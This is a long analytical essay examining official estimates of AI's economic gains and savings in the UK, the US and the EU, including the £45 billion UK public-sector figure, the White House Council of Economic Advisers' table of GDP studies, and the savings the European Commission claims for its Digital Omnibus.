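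Sponsors usually ask how much AI could add if people adopted it widely. A study of that question is unlikely to cover in much detail what happens if AI goes wrong or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The resulting estimate tends to appear alongside policy requests. In the 2023 report, Google asked for more public computing power and for regulators to have stronger reasons to consider the benefits of new technology. Microsoft's report criticised planning delays for data centres when the company had promised to spend £2.5 billion in the UK over three years, mostly on data centres. BCG, whose business includes helping firms tailor AI to their sector, found larger gains when firms do this than when they use only off-the-shelf tools.

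None of this makes the requests wrong. Clifford recommended similar things, and he could have defended them without the £400 billion figure. But his main text presents the figure as a fact about AI adoption, and Google's name does not appear until footnote 19.

A survey in Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) found that 73 percent of British workers used AI, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Only 15 percent of adults were advanced users, who reported saving 7.7 hours a week across work and private life, while beginners reported saving 2.7. People are not very good at estimating their own time savings, and saved private time doesn't appear in GDP. Still, the survey suggests that the adoption rate, which the growth models rely on heavily, is a poor guide to how much people benefit from AI.

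### What is in the £45 billion

AI accounts for only part of the £45 billion. The UK government's *State of digital government review* also counted savings from simpler procedures, moving services online and automated fraud checks. Peter Kyle called the total a "£45 billion jackpot" in the government's press release *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, which also credited Bain's support.

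The government explained the £45 billion figure only after MPs and peers asked about it. On 1 April 2025, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, gave the House of Lords a breakdown, which was reported in Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. Nine days later, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, wrote to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Her figures, as given in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, differ from Jones's on fraud.

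| Source of the saving, per year | Jones | Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating work | £36 billion | £36 billion |
| Moving services to cheaper online channels | £4 billion | £4 billion |
| Reducing fraud and error | £10 billion | £6 billion |
| Total | £50 billion | £46 billion |

Either total counts as "over £45 billion". Clark called the £36 billion a conservative estimate and gave an upper bound of £72 billion, which would raise her total to £82 billion. The review's estimate that the benefits equal 4 to 7 percent of public sector spending probably comes from this range, since £46 billion is 4 percent of about £1,150 billion and £82 billion is 7 percent of about £1,170 billion. If so, the government took its headline figure from the bottom of the range, although it had quoted the top of the IMF estimate.

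Even if the £45 billion figure is low, it is extrapolated from only part of the public sector. The Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's digital strategy team, analysed central government, the NHS and the police. Officials scaled its results up to the whole public sector, which also includes schools and local councils. A benefits office and a primary school differ a good deal in how much of their work is processing forms, so the scaling could easily introduce a large error. Jones described the starting point even more narrowly, as analysis of the civil service with case studies added.

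Clark expected the savings "over the long term", but the letter set no date for them. It also didn't give the cost of achieving them. Clark said they would need substantial investment and that officials still had to work out how much. The £45 billion is therefore a gross benefit. For example, a new system that saved £1 billion a year but cost £300 million a year to run would have a net benefit of £700 million a year. If it cost £4 billion to build, the government would need almost six years to recover that money.

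Jones expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable, meaning departments could take the money out of their budgets, but gave no percentage. When a peer asked for the cashable share, the cost and a breakdown by department, the government's reply referred back to the review (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Electronic Government*, 2025).

### "Of course it is a guess"

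Laura Gilbert set up the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team of engineers who build AI tools for government, and left in January 2025. That March, she told MPs that she had seen the method behind some of the numbers and that it was "perfectly good" for estimating possible savings (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). She said the result was a reasonable guess, "but of course it is a guess".

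Gilbert's practical objection was that the savings are spread unevenly. A few large, simple tasks offer quick gains without replacing old computer systems, but much of the rest would come from many small projects, where a team might work for a year and a half to save 1 percent. Those people could be doing something more useful, so it may never make sense to pursue the whole £45 billion. She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the government had reached that figure. She wanted ministers to choose 15 to 25 specific projects, estimate what each would achieve, and make that the target.

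Richard Pope, who helped build the government's website GOV.UK, agreed that digital services nearly always save money. But he told the committee that projects that set out to save money tend to produce services that don't work well for the public. He thought ministers might have "painted themselves into a corner" by treating AI as another word for savings. As a counterexample, he cited a new planning system for local councils, which had saved officers a lot of time through good design and, as far as he knew, contained no AI.

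Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, welcomed the explanation in Clark's letter but objected to the lack of a timetable. She was also concerned that the savings rested partly on "extrapolations and assumptions". She told Computer Weekly that governments had often failed to deliver promised technological transformations, and that this one had made a strong public commitment to a very large saving.

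That October, Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the committee that it would be "very difficult to achieve that £45 billion" without serious plans to cut staff or capital spending, according to the technology site Fudzilla. His reason was that most public spending goes on salaries and infrastructure. His objection is probably the most important, because it holds even if the estimate of time saved is right.

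A later official estimate suggests the cash share could be small. In the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, a guide to measuring the benefits of digital projects, the Government Digital Service estimated that AI could save £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion, about a sixth, was cost reduction. This estimate may cover a smaller part of the public sector than the £45 billion does, so the totals aren't directly comparable. If a sixth of the £45 billion were also cost reduction, ministers would have £7.5 billion a year to spend elsewhere, before paying for the technology.

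### The Tony Blair Institute and other estimates

Gilbert told MPs that several organisations had arrived at roughly the same total as the government. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had put the possible saving at £40 billion a year. For a study of the public sector workforce that year, the institute used GPT-4 to judge which tasks in the O*NET database AI could help with, much as Public First had done. It concluded that AI could save about a fifth of staff time. After costs, this would save £10 billion a year by the end of the parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next, provided the government turned the saved time into job cuts.

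The institute's work was open to the same doubts about a language model's judgement, but it included a timetable, an allowance for costs and an answer to Davies's question about staff, all of which were missing from the government's published account of the £45 billion. The institute also had links to the government. Clifford's plan cited one of its papers, on a different point. Gilbert told the committee that she was by then running a programme on AI for government jointly for the institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology, while still advising the technology department one day a week.

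So the closeness of one group's £40 billion total to another's £45 billion is weaker confirmation than it looks. Estimates vary widely even within one consultancy, Public First. Its 2023 report for Google found that AI could free up over £8 billion of public sector productivity. For Microsoft, it estimated savings of £12 billion by 2030 and £17 billion by 2035. *AI could be the key to unlocking a more efficient UK public*, a Google blog post by Burgess, announced Public First's estimate of up to £38 billion a year by 2030, produced for Google Cloud, which sells computing services to public bodies. That study included a survey of 415 public sector workers and covered automation as well as generative AI, so its scope could explain some of the difference.

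In the Microsoft report, Public First found that AI could help with public sector jobs only around 15 percent less, on average, than with private sector ones. The public sector employs more than one in six British workers, yet its £17 billion saving is only 3 percent of the £550 billion gain for the whole economy. The saving comes from routine tasks and administration, so it may leave out much of what AI could do for nurses or teachers. An estimate of public sector savings can evidently be several times smaller than an estimate of public sector productivity gains from the same technology.

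### What the government could show by 2026

The Treasury left the £45 billion saving out of the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departmental budgets. Asked why, Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" (HM Treasury, *Public Sector*, 2025). Leaving it out was prudent, but it also means that the Treasury did not treat the saving as money it could count on.

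A year later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was much more critical. *Rewiring the state*, published on 3 June 2026, named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as its example. The committee thought such projections damaged the government's credibility, demoralised civil servants and taught them that they would be rewarded more for optimism than for results. It also found no overall measures for judging whether the government's digital plans were working, and too little data on what public bodies spend on technology.

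The government conceded part of this in October 2026. Its financial systems do not allow it to publish yearly figures for what departments and public bodies spend on digital transformation, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It promised to consider how to improve this "over time". Without those figures, nobody can work out the net saving across government, even if every department records its benefits carefully. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, published the same month, urged the chancellor to give as much detail about savings as the previous government had.

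## The American plan and the estimates the White House published afterwards

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published with 23 pages of text, contains no forecast for GDP or productivity and no sum of money for costs or benefits. British ministers, by contrast, had three large sums to quote in January 2025. The closest the plan comes to quantifying an economic gain is the "thousands of high-paying jobs" the White House expected from a revived American semiconductor industry. Those jobs could appear even if AI made nobody outside that industry more productive.

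The plan gives no figures for its other economic claims. The White House promised a "new golden age" and expected AI to speed up productivity and create new industries. It said that breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing would raise living standards for all Americans, and that AI would complement people's work without replacing it. It was evidently not certain about the last point, because a few pages later it told the Department of Labor to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

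Some of the plan's recommendations would produce the evidence needed for a forecast. The White House asked NIST, the federal standards agency, to help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. It also asked the statistical agencies to study the effects on jobs and wages. These requests were sensible, but the plan's other measures, such as faster permits for data centres, did not depend on the results.

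### Rivalry, deregulation and history

The case for growth rests mostly on rivalry with China. The White House wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", and compared the contest to the space race. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast, because if losing to China is bad enough, the US should try to win whether AI adds 1 percent to GDP or 20 percent.

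The argument for beating China in AI is stronger for military power, which depends on relative strength, than for productivity. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI to schedule its staff gains the same amount whichever country built the best model. Beating China would also do little to fix the slow adoption that the White House said was holding AI back.

The plan also relies on deregulation. It quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that onerous rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", but doesn't estimate how much the rules reduce growth. Some of the rules it opposes did not exist yet. It objects to President Biden's executive order on AI because the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan is much more specific about environmental permits, which already slow down data centres and power lines.

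The plan also predicts that new materials, drugs and sources of energy will amount to another industrial revolution. History is a reasonable guide to how much a technology can eventually matter, but it also suggests that the gains take a long time. White House economists later pointed out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technological investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. With a similar delay, today's spending on AI would raise productivity in the 2040s.

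### The Council's table of estimates

Those economists work for the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. Six months after the plan, the Council published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which collects nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council asked whether AI could cause a second divergence.

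Four of the estimates come from businesses: the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, the consultancies McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and Goldman Sachs. The others come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Robin Hanson, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, Cristian Alonso and colleagues, and a Bank for International Settlements paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues. The last column, which is not in the Council's table, gives the growth effect if each gain is spread evenly over the stated period.

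| Study | Effect on GDP | Period | Region | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | US | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | US | 0.1 |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | US | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| McKinsey | 2.4 to 4.1% | long run | world | no date |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7 to 19.5% | long run | US | no date |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | world | 0.7 |
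| PwC | 1 to 15% | 10 years | world | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 10 years | US | 1.8 to 3.8 |
| Hanson | 45% or more | every year | world | 45 or more |

The rows can't be compared directly. Oxford Economics and McKinsey have almost the same upper figure, but Oxford's covers eight years and McKinsey's an undated "long run". If the long run were 20 years, McKinsey's annual growth effect would be less than half of Oxford's. The estimates also cover different regions. A 7 percent gain for the world could mean a very different gain for the US, since the IMF's estimates for Britain and the world show that national and global gains can differ widely.

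Hanson's row is the most misleading. The other eight rows give effects on the level of GDP, while Hanson's 45 percent is a yearly growth rate for an economy in which machines can do every human task. Over a decade, a 45 percent gain in the level of GDP, the top of Aldasoro's range, would leave an economy 1.45 times as large as it would otherwise have been, while growth of 45 percent a year would make it about 41 times its original size. The Council explained the difference in a note under the table but still wrote in the text that the effects on the level of GDP range from 1 percent to "more than 45 percent", and the "more than" can only come from Hanson.

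A smaller slip affects PwC's range, which is 1 to 15 percent in the table but 8 to 15 percent in the text. The text lists PwC among the high estimates, and a lower bound of 1 percent would make that harder to justify.

Only three of the studies cover the US over ten years. Two of them put the gain below 2 percent and the third puts it at 20 percent or more, even though they cover the same country and period, so the disagreement comes from how economists built their models. The Council did not choose between them. It suggested that AI investment in early 2025 had already ruled out the lowest few estimates, but those estimates are of productivity gains, not spending on data centres.

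For comparison, the Council put the effect of the information technology revolution on American GDP at about 14 percent, dividing a think tank's 2010 estimate of $2 trillion by 2009 GDP. On most of the estimates in the table, AI's effect would be well below that of computers and the internet, even though the paper compares AI to the Industrial Revolution.

### Forecasts for everything except AI

The Council did make its own forecasts about other policies. The same paper repeated three of them, published in June and July 2025, shortly before the AI plan.

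| Policy | The Council's own estimate |
|---|---|
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax law | more than 1 percentage point of growth a year for four years |
| Deregulation across the economy | 0.3 to 0.8 points a year for 20 years, or 6 to 17% by 2045 |
| Energy policy | 0.3 to 1.2% more GDP by 2035 |
| AI | none |

The lack of an official estimate for AI is understandable. Taxes and energy are familiar subjects with standard models, whereas a single number for AI would have been a guess between 1 and 45 percent. Declining to give one was more honest than picking the top of a range. But by January 2026, the White House had estimated the benefits of removing regulations in general and still had no estimate of the value of AI or the cost of AI regulation in particular.

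### What the Council conceded

The Council wrote that it would focus on what people can measure today because AI's future effect was uncertain. It warned that some AI investments would lose money. It was also more doubtful about jobs than the plan had been. It thought past technologies had usually increased employment, but that AI could be an exception if it learned to work as independently as people do, or if it raised productivity without creating demand for new kinds of work.

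The Council also recognised that total factor productivity, the measure that matters most, responds to new technology only after a delay, so it tracked investment, the performance of AI models and adoption instead. None of these shows a gain in output. Adoption is also hard to measure. The Council reported that 78 percent of organisations used AI in 2024, that 45 percent of businesses paid for an AI subscription, and that about 10 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025. A forecaster could defend starting from any of these figures, but the results would be very different.

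The international figures don't clearly support a divergence either. The US had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. But the Council also cited Microsoft's finding that the best American models were only 11 months ahead of Israel's, the last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200. People in Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude more per head than Americans did. If most of the gains come from using AI, a country can do well without leading in building it. Poor countries could still fall behind because richer countries adopt AI faster, but a gap in adoption is different from the race in the AI plan.

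The biggest omission is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Council defined as a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can. Following Hanson, it wrote that AI able to do every human task would lead to "absolutely explosive growth" and a very different world. It called AGI's implications, "both economic and otherwise", important to study further but "generally outside the scope" of its analysis.

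Leaving AGI out is defensible, because most models of AI's effects start from an economy like today's and estimate which tasks become cheaper, an approach that stops making sense if machines can do all the tasks. Just before setting the subject aside, the Council noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something more capable. Its estimates are therefore mostly for a weaker technology than the one these companies are trying to create. They exclude the largest possible gains and many of the scenarios behind concerns about catastrophic risk.

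The Council's own data make the exclusion look temporary. It reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and that future AI would probably be very different from today's. But its claim that AI agents could not carry out substantial projects alone, or fully replace a remote assistant, relied on a March 2025 post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At the reported rate, AI would have been able to complete tasks nearly three times as long by the time the Council published its paper.

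### The 2026 Economic Report of the President

In April 2026 the paper became a chapter of the president's annual economic report, titled *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the text is the same, including the statement about AGI. The chapter makes one useful correction to the table, replacing Hanson's "≥45%" with "See note", but the note explains only that Hanson's figure is not a level effect, so readers have to find the 45 percent a year in the text. The chapter keeps the range of 1 to "more than 45 percent" and both versions of PwC's range. The report still has no Council estimate for AI.

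The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), another chapter of the report, forecasts GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over the 11 years of the federal budget window. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes independent forecasts for Congress, expected 1.8 percent a year through 2036, according to the think tank AEI.

The CBO expected wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth, but by only 0.1 percentage points a year. Third Way, another think tank, explained that this was an addition to total factor productivity (TFP) growth and that the CBO's previous outlook had not highlighted AI. After ten years, TFP would be about 1 percent higher, which is close to the estimates from Acemoglu and Penn Wharton at the bottom of the Council's table.

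The White House's other estimates suggest that the gap of 1.2 points between the two growth forecasts may not reflect the administration's hopes for AI. The *Economic Report of the President* (2026) estimates that the tax law raises GDP by 4.6 to 4.9 percent over four years, which is about 0.4 points a year if spread over all 11 years. Adding the Council's figures for deregulation and energy gives a total of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points a year. This sum is rough, since the CBO's forecast already includes some effect from the tax law and the policies may overlap, but on these numbers the administration could reach 3.0 percent growth, or come close, without AI.

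### Growth figures from officials

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was less cautious. On 10 October 2025 he predicted on a podcast that AI would "drive 4 or 5% GDP growth for the next few years" if the government let innovators get on with their work. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks the podcast's forecasts, quotes the remark, in which Sacks named no study.

Economists put trend American growth at around 2 percent a year, according to Reuters' *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026). If that is what growth would be without AI, Sacks was predicting an extra 2 to 3 percentage points a year. In the Council's table, only Aldasoro and colleagues have a dated level effect that large. If "a few years" means three, the economy would end up 6 to 9 percent larger than it would have been without AI, about the same gain that Goldman Sachs expected for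 the world economy over ten years. Some of the growth Sacks predicted would presumably come from building data centres, which can raise GDP quickly, but only for as long as the spending keeps rising.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, also talked about 4 percent growth that month, though not in connection with AI. *US Looking at Close to 4% Economic Growth in 3Q, Hassett Says* (Pearson, 2025) quoted his estimate for the third quarter. The White House later put growth in that quarter at 4.4 percent, slightly above his estimate. This is an annualised rate, meaning the growth the country would have if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Growth fell to 0.7 percent in the fourth quarter, when the federal government shut down for 43 days, and was 2.0 percent over the year as a whole.

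By December Hassett was linking faster growth to AI. He argued that AI's productivity gains were larger than those of the 1990s computer boom, and thought productivity growth could reach 4 percent in 2026.

Predictions rose further in 2026. In a Reuters report on the CBO's forecasts, Lawder and Cowan wrote that administration officials expected growth of 3 to 4 percent for the year. They also wrote that, under recent predictions, first-quarter growth could top 6 percent, helped by investment in factories and AI data centres. First-quarter growth was then reported at 2 percent.

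In Fox Business's *Hassett forecasts 4% growth*, Hassett still credited an "AI productivity boom" with raising company earnings. In May he told Fox News that growth could be above 4, 5 or "even six" percent because the capital stock was growing so fast. That reason points to capital deepening rather than a gain in efficiency. *Hassett* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, pointed out that it was unclear which period he meant, and that the administration's own budget projected growth of 3.4 percent for 2026 and 3.1 percent afterwards.

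In May 2026, after leaving his post in March, Sacks wrote that AI was "already 75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter. This claim is the easiest to trace. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, matched it to official data showing that investment in information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2 percent, or 76 percent of the total.

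The 76 percent figure is calculated correctly, but it should not all be attributed to AI, because these categories also include a drug company's research and ordinary office software. Shares of growth can also mislead, because imports are subtracted. Consumer spending contributed 1.08 points in the same quarter, which is 54 percent of growth by the same method, so the two shares add up to 130 percent. Much of the equipment in a data centre is imported, so AI's net contribution was smaller than 76 percent even before excluding the unrelated research and software.

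Sacks used the figure to argue that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". While still in office, he had made a milder argument, warning that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that this investment accounted for nearly half of growth in the first half of the year. Asianet Newsable misreported the figure as nearly half of GDP. The recession warning is plausible, since a sudden fall in such a large category of spending would hurt the economy. But it concerns a collapse in investment, so it is little help to policymakers in estimating the cost of a safety rule that leaves most of that investment in place.

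Other officials have bigger hopes for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that faster productivity growth could repair the public finances with less pain from spending cuts, and Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has argued that such growth could hold down inflation and allow lower interest rates. If they are wrong about the timing, the country could end up with more debt or higher inflation than they planned for. Output per hour did jump strongly at times, but Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, attributed the improvements of 2025 to automation that companies had bought during the pandemic's labour shortages (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also judged AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far. Reuters reported that by October 2026 even Warsh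 had accepted that the timing and shape of the gains were still unknown.

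## The EU's competitiveness documents and the savings claimed for simpler digital rules

European officials promised less growth from AI than Hassett or Sacks did. Most of the economic figures in the EU's competitiveness documents describe how far Europe has fallen behind, how few companies use AI, or how much should be invested. The most detailed estimate of a benefit came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, and calculated what businesses would save on administration.

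### Draghi's gap with America

Draghi began by comparing EU and US output. At constant prices, the EU's was a little over 15 percent lower in 2002 and 30 percent lower in 2023. Adjusting for Europe's lower prices reduces the 2023 gap to 12 percent. The gap per person was much larger, at 34 percent, because the EU has about a third more people than the US. Draghi attributed around 70 percent of the per-person gap to lower productivity. Most of the rest comes from Europeans working fewer hours.

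The 30 percent gap had roughly doubled in two decades. The gap per person, which is the better guide to living standards, had grown by only three points from 31 percent in 2002, so it looks more like a long-standing shortfall than a recent collapse.

Outside the technology sector, EU productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity since 2000, which is the evidence that Europe missed the digital revolution. This is slightly at odds with Draghi's advice on AI, which stressed adoption by established industries. If the American lead came mostly from producing technology, Europe could buy AI from American companies, use it widely and still fall further behind. Draghi partly addressed this problem by also calling for more European computing power and AI models. Higher productivity in industries such as carmaking would be worth having even if the gap with America stayed the same.

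Draghi called for an extra €750 to 800 billion of investment a year, equal to 4.4 to 4.7 percent of the EU's GDP in 2023. About €450 billion would go to the energy transition, €50 billion to defence, €150 billion to digital technology, and the remaining €100 to 150 billion to research and innovation. The digital share had to cover things like broadband and chips as well as AI, so AI accounts for only a small part of the best-known figure in the report.

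Draghi did not forecast AI's effect on productivity. European productivity is just under 80 percent of the American level, so AI would have to raise it by more than 25 percent to close the gap on its own, even if American productivity stopped growing.

### What the Commission's AI documents measured

The 13 percent that von der Leyen cited to reporters at the launch of the Competitiveness Compass was an AI adoption rate. It matches a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which found that 13.5 percent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2024.

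The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 calls trustworthy AI "pivotal for economic growth" but gives no growth or productivity figure to support this. The numbers in its opening pages are mostly inputs, such as €10 billion for supercomputers and related services between 2021 and 2027.

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) followed in October. It is the document most concerned with adoption, and covers ten industries and the public sector. The Commission wanted organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, which it called an "AI first policy". It wrote that AI could speed up productivity growth, but the strategy contains no estimate of how much AI would add to productivity or GDP.

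| Document | Figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass (at its launch) | 13% of companies | adoption | Eurostat |
| AI Continent | €200 billion | InvestAI, an investment pledge | Commission |
| AI Continent | over 6,800 start-ups | size of the AI industry | appliedAI Institute |
| Apply AI | 13.5% of companies, 12.6% of smaller ones | adoption | Eurostat |
| Apply AI | about €1 billion | money from existing EU programmes | Commission |
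| Apply AI | 67% of workers | say AI helps them work faster | Cedefop, the EU's training agency |

Only the last row is about productivity, and it is weak evidence. It presumably describes workers who already used AI, since so few companies had adopted it. It also doesn't show how much time these workers saved or whether their employers produced more as a result.

The missing growth estimate is more surprising because the European Commission wrote that recent advances were "paving the way" towards AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and that AI was becoming a factor of production alongside traditional inputs. Either development would have large economic effects. The strategy leaves measuring them to a new AI Observatory, which is to develop indicators of AI's impact on each sector and on jobs. The Commission also plans to use the Observatory's work to propose a target for public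 and private investment in AI. A target for output would have been more useful, because a government can meet an investment target even if it spends the money badly.

### The €5 billion saving

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the saving in administrative costs at up to €5 billion by 2029.

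The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposals, adds up the savings from each measure and estimates that businesses would save up to €1.336 billion a year. It assumes that the changes would apply from early 2027. Three years of these savings plus €1.044 billion of one-off savings gives the total of €5.05 billion. The table groups the measures and shows the savings in millions of euros.

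| Measure | One-off | Each year | Total by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners on websites | none | 820 | 2,460 |
| Changes to the AI Act | none | 429 | 1,288 |
| Lighter rules for custom-made data services | 1,016 | none | 1,016 |
| Everything else | 28 | 86 | 287 |

Nearly half of the €5 billion in claimed savings comes from cookie banners, and only about a quarter from the AI Act. The total uses the top of every range, but using the bottom would lower it only to €4.6 billion. Public authorities would save up to another €1 billion, also mostly from cookie banners.

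The yearly saving claimed for the omnibus is small, at 0.008 percent of the EU's GDP of about €17 trillion. It is also less than 4 percent of the €37.5 billion a year that the Commission aims to save by cutting administrative burdens by a quarter.

The same announcement included a much larger figure for European Business Wallets, a digital tool that companies could use to prove their identity and sign documents. The wallets "could unlock another €150 billion" in savings each year. The European Commission's *Digital package*, a set of questions and answers, makes this conditional on all companies adopting them. Earlier in 2025, the Commission had put the entire recurring administrative cost of doing business in the EU at about €150 billion a year. The two sums presumably cover different costs, because companies could also use the wallets when dealing with each other. Otherwise, the wallets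 would have to eliminate the entire administrative cost to save that much.

### How officials priced the AI Act changes

The European Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million a year, including a small saving for public authorities.

| Change | Saving a year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
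| Rules on high-risk AI wait for technical standards | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| The EU's AI Office takes over some national supervision | €3.7 million | 62 posts × €60,000 |
| Mid-sized companies write less documentation | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| Exempted systems need no registration | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies × €100 |

The largest item, the saving on staff training, is based on a rough estimate of €1,000 per company. Officials found it difficult to estimate training costs across 27 countries and had only a small survey, in which 36 percent of respondents expected to pay between nothing and €10,000 a year. They reasoned that the true average was much lower, because large companies were overrepresented and many companies would train their staff anyway. They settled on "up to" €1,000 but multiplied it by the number of companies using AI as if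 it were the average. If the average were €300, the saving would fall to €67 million.

Under the same formula, the saving would grow to €1.24 billion if 75 percent of companies used AI by 2030, which is the EU's target. The policy would appear more valuable just because more companies had adopted AI, even if the training requirement had not slowed them down.

The second item concerns high-risk AI, the Act's category for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Compliance costs companies less once standards bodies have written detailed technical standards, but those were late. The European Commission had originally estimated yearly costs of €100 to 500 million for compliance and €100 million for verification, and it assumed that missing standards would raise these costs by 34 percent.

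That percentage comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20 percent said over 80 percent more, 13 percent said 50 to 80 percent more, and 27 percent said 20 to 50 percent more. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The averaging method isn't shown, but this reproduces it:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.13 × 65) + (0.27 × 35) ≈ 34

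The calculation works only if it counts companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million, so officials seem to have been too cautious here. The sample is a bigger concern, because the survey had only 44 responses and companies chose which sections to answer. The published percentages fit three, two and four companies in a group of 15, or perhaps a group of 30. The estimate of up to €204 million a year may therefore depend on the guesses of nine companies.

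Officials counted this saving in 2027, 2028 and 2029, but it can last only as long as the standards are missing, and the proposal itself would have brought the last of the high-risk rules into force by August 2028. This overstates the saving. However, a company that doesn't have to comply yet avoids the whole cost during the delay, and officials counted only the extra third, which understates the saving. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

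The estimated saving for mid-sized companies contains a simpler mistake. Officials assumed that the EU has 38,000 of them, that 41 percent use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of the developers fall under the Act's requirements. That comes to about 520 companies. The published figure is 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41 percent is left out. Correcting the mistake would lower the saving from €2.5 million to about €1 million. This would hardly affect the total, but the mistake suggests that the figures weren't checked carefully.

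The true saving could be higher than €433 million, because the European Commission left out changes to several other rules when it had no reliable evidence of what those rules cost. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, calls the projected savings an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation". The centre expected many of the amendments to leave the law no clearer, in which case compliance would not get cheaper. The estimate is one-sided in that it subtracts nothing for protection that people lose or receive later.

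*A Digital Omnibus*, a study by Skiotytė for the European Parliament's internal market committee, separates administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. This distinction also helps in assessing the claimed savings. Everyone gains from dropping a form that nobody reads. If a company no longer has to train its staff, it saves money, but the company or its customers may later suffer from mistakes that the training would have prevented.

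### What happened to the proposal in 2026

Lawmakers handled the AI Act changes separately and much faster than the rest. The original rules on high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, so a late agreement would have been of little use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a 16 June press release, announced that members had approved the changes along with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. National governments gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law then entered into force, according to *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* from the Slovenian news site Siol.

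In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the AI research project ALFIE, Philip Haynes described the adopted law as a mixture. The law delays some requirements and simplifies others for smaller organisations, but adds restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes. The Commission estimated savings of €297 to 433 million for its own proposal, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the adopted law will save.

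The rest of the package was far behind. Member states agreed their position on the data and privacy changes only on 21 October 2026, Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for the German site netzpolitik.org. They wanted fewer cookie banners but, by Rudl's account, only a limited reduction. This matters for the €5 billion because cookie banners are the largest item in it. About three quarters of the total depended on laws that the EU had not yet passed. If those laws start in 2028 instead of 2027, businesses lose a year of savings and the total falls by €0.9 billion.

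After these delays, *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for the marketing trade published that October, still gave the package's headline saving as €5 billion by 2029.

### The IMF's estimate for Europe

Savings on paperwork are not the same as productivity gains. The best available estimate of AI's effect on European productivity comes from the IMF. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI would raise productivity by around 1 percent in total over five years. It describes the gains as modest, though larger than Acemoglu's estimates for the US. A blog post that November, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), gives the figure as about 1.1 percent.

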